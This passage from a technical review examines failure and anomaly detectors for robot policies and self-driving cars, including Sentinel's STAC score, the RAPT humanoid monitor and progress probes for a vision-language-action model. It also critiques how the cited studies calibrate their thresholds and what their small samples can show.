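Römer and colleagues report the second row as their main result, but its threshold has no guarantee for whole runs because it bounds the chance of a false alarm at each step separately, and these chances add up. The first row uses a threshold from the theorem, but its 16% false-alarm rate exceeds the nominal rates of 1–10%. The tests included successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, which the theorem does not cover. The researchers also trained the novelty score on the same runs they used for calibration, and acknowledge that the theorem strictly requires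 separate runs.

On the two physical tasks, balanced accuracy was 85% for folding a rope into a pretzel and 96% for pushing a chair, compared with 72% and 80% using the novelty signal alone. Each task had only ten successful runs for training and calibration, and Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the five test tasks, so results on a new task could be worse.

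### Successes far from the data

The thesis directly tests whether distance from familiar data indicates failure. In a simulated task, two robots had to close a box of unfamiliar size, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Three scores based on the similarity of image features to those from familiar runs flagged every failure, but also every success.

The thesis's own system, Sentinel, checks whether the robot keeps to its plan. At each decision, the policy generates possible action sequences for the next few seconds, and these sequences partly overlap in time with those from the previous decision. Sentinel's score, STAC, measures how much the two sets differ over the shared period and adds up the differences during the run. Sentinel flags a run when this total exceeds the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs. In the box task, one version of STAC caught 99% of the failures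 and flagged 7% of the successes.

STAC cannot detect a robot that consistently follows a bad plan, so Sentinel also sends video to a vision-language model, which judges whether the task is progressing. In a real-world test, a mobile robot had to push a chair into place, and ten of its 20 runs failed. STAC alone caught eight failures with one false alarm, and the video check alone caught nine with none. Together they caught all ten with one false alarm, on average 9.6 seconds into the run, compared with 12.9 seconds for the video check alone. The thesis's stated aim is to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

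Twenty runs are too few to estimate either rate precisely. One false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and ten detections in ten failed runs are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

Adding up scores over a run also raises the total for long runs. If every step adds 0.1 and successful runs last about 100 steps, a threshold of 11 flags any run still going after 110 steps, even if nothing unusual has happened. Römer and colleagues found that such totals detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer, so the alarms come late.

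### A humanoid that monitors its own joints

A walking robot can fall within a second or two, and it has many sensors that can fail separately. RAPT, which Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid, checks the robot's internal sensor readings 50 times a second. A recurrent network, trained on normal movement in simulation, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reading o. Apart from a constant, the reading's score is

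log σ + (o − μ)²/(2σ²)

A deviation of 0.1 adds 12.5 to a joint's score if its readings normally vary by 0.02, but only 0.5 if they normally vary by 0.1. RAPT raises an alarm if any reading's score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than five standard deviations, or if the average score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than three. In simulation, checking readings separately caught more anomalies than averaging their scores, because a fault often affects only a few joints.

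This threshold is not conformal because, Munn and colleagues argue, conformal thresholds are hard to use across so many readings when rare spikes can be harmless and false alarms must be very few. They calibrated the thresholds for the physical robot on three one-minute runs, which adapts them to permanent differences between simulation and hardware. However, RAPT can then treat any fault already present during those runs as normal.

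The hardware test comprised 15 normal runs and 63 with deliberate problems, including pushes, collisions, extra weight and motor failures. The range check in the first row also flags readings outside fixed limits. Deep SVDD is the distance-to-centre detector from the handover experiments:

| Monitor | Anomalous runs caught | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
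| RAPT alone | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 |

RAPT's one false alarm came in a ten-minute run, which contains about 30,000 checks. In simulation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per episode, RAPT caught between 67% and 75% of anomalies, depending on the task. The calculation takes 1.6 milliseconds, so any delay comes mainly from the score rising slowly after a fault begins. Alarms can trigger a stop, a recovery movement or a controlled fall.

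These results show that a single model can monitor a complex robot in real time. But the runs are labeled for anomalies, not harm, so the results do not show how many alarms came early enough to prevent damage.

### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, score lack of progress instead of novelty. They studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A linear formula, fitted to the model's internal activations during successful runs, estimates what share of the task remains. The score is

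estimated share remaining − (1 − t/T)

where t is the elapsed time and T is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 75% gives a score of 0.35. The method sets its threshold on held-out successful runs, with the same type of calibration as FIPER.

In simulation, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% halfway, 54% at three quarters and 64% by the end. Once a run exceeds the average length, the expected share remaining becomes negative, which raises the score even if the estimate has reached zero. Some late detections may therefore reflect elapsed time more than anything in the activations.

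On a physical arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors over 120 runs of six tasks, half of them failures. They labelled when each failure happened and measured AUROC for telling the steps after it from all other steps:

| Score | Reported average | Plain mean of the six tasks | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
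| FIPER, novelty only | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| FIPER, action entropy only | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Sentinel's STAC | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The reported averages favour the progress probe, but the plain means favour FAIL-Detect. The probe's worst task was pouring coffee beans, where a spill can be hard to see and can happen even when the robot's actions look normal. When the researchers left this task out of the probe's training, its AUROC on the task rose from 0.26 to 0.84. With only 20 test runs per task, this reversal suggests the individual figures are unreliable.

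STAC performed poorly here but succeeded at chair pushing, so a monitor that works with one robot and policy may fail with another. The hardware comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, which an engineer would need before using any of these scores to trigger a fallback.

### Cars and the time a driver needs

Tests for driving have focused on recognizing unfamiliar images. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) added a saliency step to highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output, then used an autoencoder to score the result. This method outperformed earlier detectors in self-driving experiments. The saliency step could reduce the influence of irrelevant scenery, but it could also hide an obstacle that the driving network ignores. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) proposed a different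 autoencoder design to improve on Richter and Roy's detector. Researchers have also tested autoencoders in driving simulators by gradually adding rain, fog, snow or darkness and recording when the car crashed or left the road.

After a car detects an unfamiliar scene, the driver needs time to take over. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels between 57 and 771 metres in that time. If its camera detects an unfamiliar obstacle 100 metres ahead, the car reaches it in 3.3 seconds, before many drivers would be ready. Automatic braking at 5 metres per second squared would stop the car in 90 metres, but stopping on a motorway risks a collision from behind.

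A novelty gate for a fast car therefore needs to trigger an automatic fallback, with human takeover reserved for problems the car can detect well in advance. There appears to be no public account of a deployed fleet that uses a single-model novelty gate to trigger handovers, and so no published rate of false alarms or missed hazards for one on public roads. Companies may use such detectors without disclosing them.
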